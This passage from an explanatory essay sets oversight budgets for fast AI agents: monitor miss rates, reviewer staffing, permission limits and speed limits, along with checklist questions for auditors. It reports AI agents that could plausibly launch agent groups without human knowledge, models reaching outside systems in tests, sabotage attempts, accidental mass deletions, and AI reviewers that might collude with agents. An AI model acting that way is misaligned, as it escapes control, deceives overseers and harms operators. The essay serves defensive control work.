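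Outside reviewers have not supplied a number either. The evaluation organisation METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported an earlier "very low" rating for the risk that its models would automate research. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, finds that agents at these companies "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a small group of agents running without human knowledge. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

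Some AI leaders give personal estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all (if the worst fears come true)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. His estimate covers AI as a whole, not the residual risk of Anthropic's work. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has given a figure of 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess".

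The MIRI essay compares Compton's limit with a risk of 5%, the lower of two median answers in a 2023 survey of AI experts. That is about 17,000 times Compton's limit. The author concedes that the 5% is the total risk from an entire field, not the yearly risk from one project, and that the comparison leaves out the benefits of AI. Even so, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk of this kind from a plane or a drug.

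The labs have a reasonable excuse for not publishing a figure for catastrophe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead. Other industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments that an operation is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The labs have much less excuse for not publishing figures for deleted files and leaked credentials, which happen often enough to count.

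### One budget at four speeds

The table sets the same limit for the example agent at each speed, one serious harm in 1,000 years. It assumes that a monitor checks every action and wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless ones, the rate Anthropic measured for its two-stage classifier in employees' normal work. A person spends five minutes on each false alarm and has 1,800 hours a year for reviewing, since training and meetings take up the rest of a 2,000-hour working year. The response time is the longest delay in which the agent can take no more than 25 unreviewed actions.

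| | Human pace | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions a year | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Dangerous actions a year | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Required miss probability, $q$ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| False alarms a year | 400 | 4,000 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Hours spent on false alarms | 33 | 333 | 3,333 | 33,333 |
| Full-time reviewers for false alarms | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 18.5 |
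| Response time | 30 minutes | 3 minutes | 18 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Reviewers needed to read every action for one minute | 0.9 | 9 | 93 | 926 |

Anthropic's classifier has a measured miss rate of 11%, which nearly meets the requirement when the agent works at human pace. The company's human testers missed 86%, so they would meet it only if the agent worked at about a ninth of that pace. If the agent worked a thousand times faster than a human, the classifier would miss 1,100 times as many dangerous actions as the budget allows.

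The 18 or 19 people who handle alerts would each deal with 12 an hour all day, the long-term limit in control-room standards. Only about one alert in 41 would be real. If the monitor can safely skip nine-tenths of the actions, such as file reads, two reviewers are enough, but $q$ still has to be $10^{-4}$.

Those reviewers can also undo the monitor's work. If they mistakenly release a fraction $r$ of the dangerous actions that the monitor flagged, the overall miss probability is

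$$q = q_m + (1-q_m)\,r$$

where $q_m$ is the monitor's own miss probability. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the best prompt approved 24% of unsafe requests. With a perfect monitor and reviewers like these, 2,400 dangerous actions a year would still go ahead, causing 2.4 serious harms. Even reviewers who released only one real alert in 100 would exceed the budget a hundredfold.

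A safer approach is to leave flagged actions blocked and have the agent look for another way to finish its task. People could then reconsider only the small share of alerts where the agent has no alternative. If they wrongly release one real alert in 100, they can reconsider at most 1% of all alerts before their mistakes use up the allowance. At a thousandfold speedup, this is about 4,000 alerts a year, or 340 hours of work. This approach needs fewer staff, but some harmless work never gets done.

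These requirements depend on the assumed dangerous fraction. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous instead of one in 10,000, every value of $q$ in the table has to be ten times lower.

### What a factor of ten costs

An operator whose agent exceeds its budget can improve the monitor, hire reviewers, remove permissions, limit the damage or slow the agent down. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum post, argues that a main purpose of a risk model is to show which factors contribute most to the risk, so that people know which remedies to prioritize.

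Srivastava and Sah's rule is to keep moving money to whatever reduces expected loss most per dollar, until an extra dollar would reduce it equally everywhere. They infer that companies with highly automated systems should spend less on improving the AI model and more on oversight. This does not follow from their equation, because preventing a failure is worth more when most failures go through unchecked, which favors improving the model. Their conclusion is right only if weak oversight is cheap to improve, which it may well be.

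A developer can make a monitor miss fewer dangerous actions by letting it block more. On real cases of overreach, Anthropic's full two-stage system missed 2.6 times as many dangerous actions as its fast filter working alone, but the filter alone raised 21 times as many false alarms. At a thousandfold speedup, that would mean 8.5 million false alarms a year, enough to occupy nearly 400 reviewers. Developers may not accept so many false alarms. According to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, OpenAI deliberately let its code-checking tool catch fewer problems so that its warnings would be more reliable, because people bypass noisy tools.

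Giving the checker better information takes much less effort. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Code's checker missed about one-eighth as many out-of-scope actions when the task's scope was stated. But stating the scope provides this gain only once per task, and later gains are harder. Confirming each further tenfold reduction in misses also takes ten times as many test actions.

Human reviewers are expensive from the start. Suppose a tenth of the agent's actions need approval, which is 10 million prompts a year at a thousandfold speedup. One overloaded reviewer would miss about 94% of the dangerous ones. Reading every prompt carefully, at 50 an hour, would take 111 people and only bring $q$ down to 0.1. Hiring more people to share the same prompts would not lower it further. A second group of 111 could check everything again, but if the two groups' misses had the same 0.09 correlation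 as those of Anthropic's testers and classifier, together they would still miss 1.8% of the dangerous prompts. The agent would also have to wait for two people to approve a tenth of its actions, so it could hardly work a thousand times as fast as a person.

Removing permissions reduces the number of dangerous actions instead of catching more of them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI took this approach after its models reached outside systems during tests, tightening network access and permissions across its research systems. This helps most when a few kinds of action cause most of the danger. If commands on shared servers make up 1% of the agent's actions and nearly all demands, and the operator withdraws nine-tenths of those commands, demands fall to about a ninth of their previous number.

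If the agent can no longer run server commands, people may have to do that work instead. At a thousandfold speedup, the agent would lose 900,000 commands a year. At five minutes each, people would need 75,000 hours to run them, or 42 full-time jobs. If the agent never needed most of those commands, people would have almost no extra work. Withdrawing them all would reduce demands about a hundredfold, and the remaining hundred or so a year would come from file reads and small edits that the agent cannot work without.

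Backups, spending caps and holding periods lower $g$, whether or not the monitor detects anything. They mainly require storage, delay and repair time. With today's classifier, repairing the fast agent's damage at two hours an incident would take more than one person working full time. Irreversible harms limit how far $g$ can fall. If a fifth of the serious harms are leaks, for example, backups and caps can reduce $g$ by a factor of five at most.

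Slowing the agent tenfold has the most predictable effect. Demands, false alarms and the required staff all fall to a tenth, and the permitted response time becomes ten times as long. The risk per unit of work stays the same, and the operator gives up nine-tenths of the agent's output, or less if the limit covers only risky actions.

No single remedy reduces the example agent's expected serious harms from 1.1 a year to 0.001. The next table combines three remedies for the agent whose server commands cause most of the demands.

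| Remedy added | Serious harms expected a year with $q = 0.11$ | Value of $q$ that would meet the target |
|---|---|---|
| None, at 1,000 times human pace | 1.1 | 0.0001 |
| Withdraw nine-tenths of server commands | 0.12 | 0.0009 |
| Make four-fifths of serious harms recoverable | 0.024 | 0.0045 |
| Slow the agent to 100 times human pace | 0.0024 | 0.045 |

The monitor then has to cut the number of dangerous actions it misses by a factor of 2.4, about the reduction Anthropic's fast filter achieved by blocking more. That improvement is achievable, and confirming it takes fewer than 100 clean tests. The calculation assumes that the remaining server commands are as dangerous as before and that the monitor catches the same share of them. If the operator withdraws the crude commands and keeps those whose danger is hard to see, $q$ will rise.

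### The case for AI reviewers

No company will hire 926 people to watch one fleet of agents, and those people would probably catch less than an AI reviewer would. An AI reviewer can read every action, respond within seconds and run in as many copies as the agent. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers ahead of human responders: probes that read a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

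Such layers can greatly reduce human work. If three layers each passed on a tenth of the false alarms they received, 400,000 a year would shrink to 400, the same number as at human pace. But unlike layers of protection, each layer that screens alerts adds a chance of dropping a real case. If each wrongly dismissed 1% of the real alerts it received, the three together would lose about 3%, which is 300 times the required $q$ if a dismissed alert lets the action run. Anthropic's two-stage monitoring has already lost cases this way. It flagged two large accidental deletions of computing jobs, but neither case reached a researcher.

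A second objection is that AI reviewers may share the agent's blind spots or collude with it, and the evidence so far does not rule this out at the required level. OpenAI's monitor caught every attempt by an agent to sabotage the company's code in a test, but miclchen notes that OpenAI called the task unrealistically easy for the monitor. People may also stop understanding their own systems if they see only what several AI models pass on.

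These are good reasons to let AI reviewers block actions but not release what another safeguard has blocked. An AI reviewer that can only block may waste work, but it cannot raise $q$. An operator can then use human hours for work that does not grow with the agent's speed, such as setting permissions, planting test actions and checking a random sample of the actions the reviewers passed.

### The case for speed limits

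A speed limit works even if nobody knows the monitor's true miss probability. It also lets the operator match the agent's speed to the slowest part of the response. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI can stop a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction. An agent working a thousand times as fast as a person takes about 490 actions in that time. To keep it to 25 actions, the operator would have to limit the agent to about 51 times human pace, or less if someone first has to notice the problem and decide to stop the agent.

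The obvious objection is that a company loses output when it slows its agents to a tenth of their speed, and may lose customers to one that doesn't. AI companies have faced the same problem in deciding how fast to develop models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the company's pace of development to stronger safeguards, and eWeek reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type in August 2026. But OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that pacing the frontier will require labs to act together and governments to change the labs' incentives. Anthropic has warned investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to adopt adequate safety measures, according to the Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

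Pausing development or limiting capability does not necessarily limit how fast an agent acts. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but an AI system no more capable than a person could still take a thousand actions in the time a person takes one.

A limit on action speed is easier for one company to adopt alone, because the company can apply it only to risky actions, such as payments, and lose little output. The losses are far greater where the work depends on speed, as in defending a network against an attacker who also uses fast agents. Waiting can do more harm there than a mistaken action, so the operator should count harm from delay in the same budget as harm from mistakes.

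### Checking someone else's budget

A customer, regulator or insurer who receives an oversight budget from another organisation can ask the following.

- What counts as serious harm, and is the tolerable risk per year, per task or per agent? A limit of one in 1,000 per agent allows one serious harm a year on average across 1,000 agents.
- Who chose the limit, and do the people who could be harmed know about it? Astronauts accept NASA's odds knowingly, but a customer whose records an agent handles may never have seen the figure.
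- Does the budget use the highest speed and the largest number of copies that the operator permits? A yearly average can hide a week in which the agents outrun every reviewer.
- Does $q$ include actions that nobody checks, actions caught too late and alerts that someone wrongly dismissed? A monitor's score on a test set leaves out all three.
- How much of the time was the safeguard actually running? The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse of eleven months. If $q$ has to be $10^{-4}$ and the agent never stops, even a flawless monitor can be off for only 53 minutes a year.
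- If the operator multiplies the miss probabilities of several safeguards, has anyone tested them on the same dangerous actions?
- How many false alarms does each reviewer handle in an hour, and who covers nights and weekends? An agent that runs all year needs about five full-time people to keep one reviewer's seat filled.
- Which inputs are measurements and which are guesses? If the dangerous fraction could be ten times higher than assumed, the budget should still hold at that value or state what the operator would do.
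- Who has to slow or stop the agents when they exceed the budget, and can that person change the limit instead? thezvi expects labs to revise a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.
- Has an outsider with access to the underlying records tried to reproduce the result?
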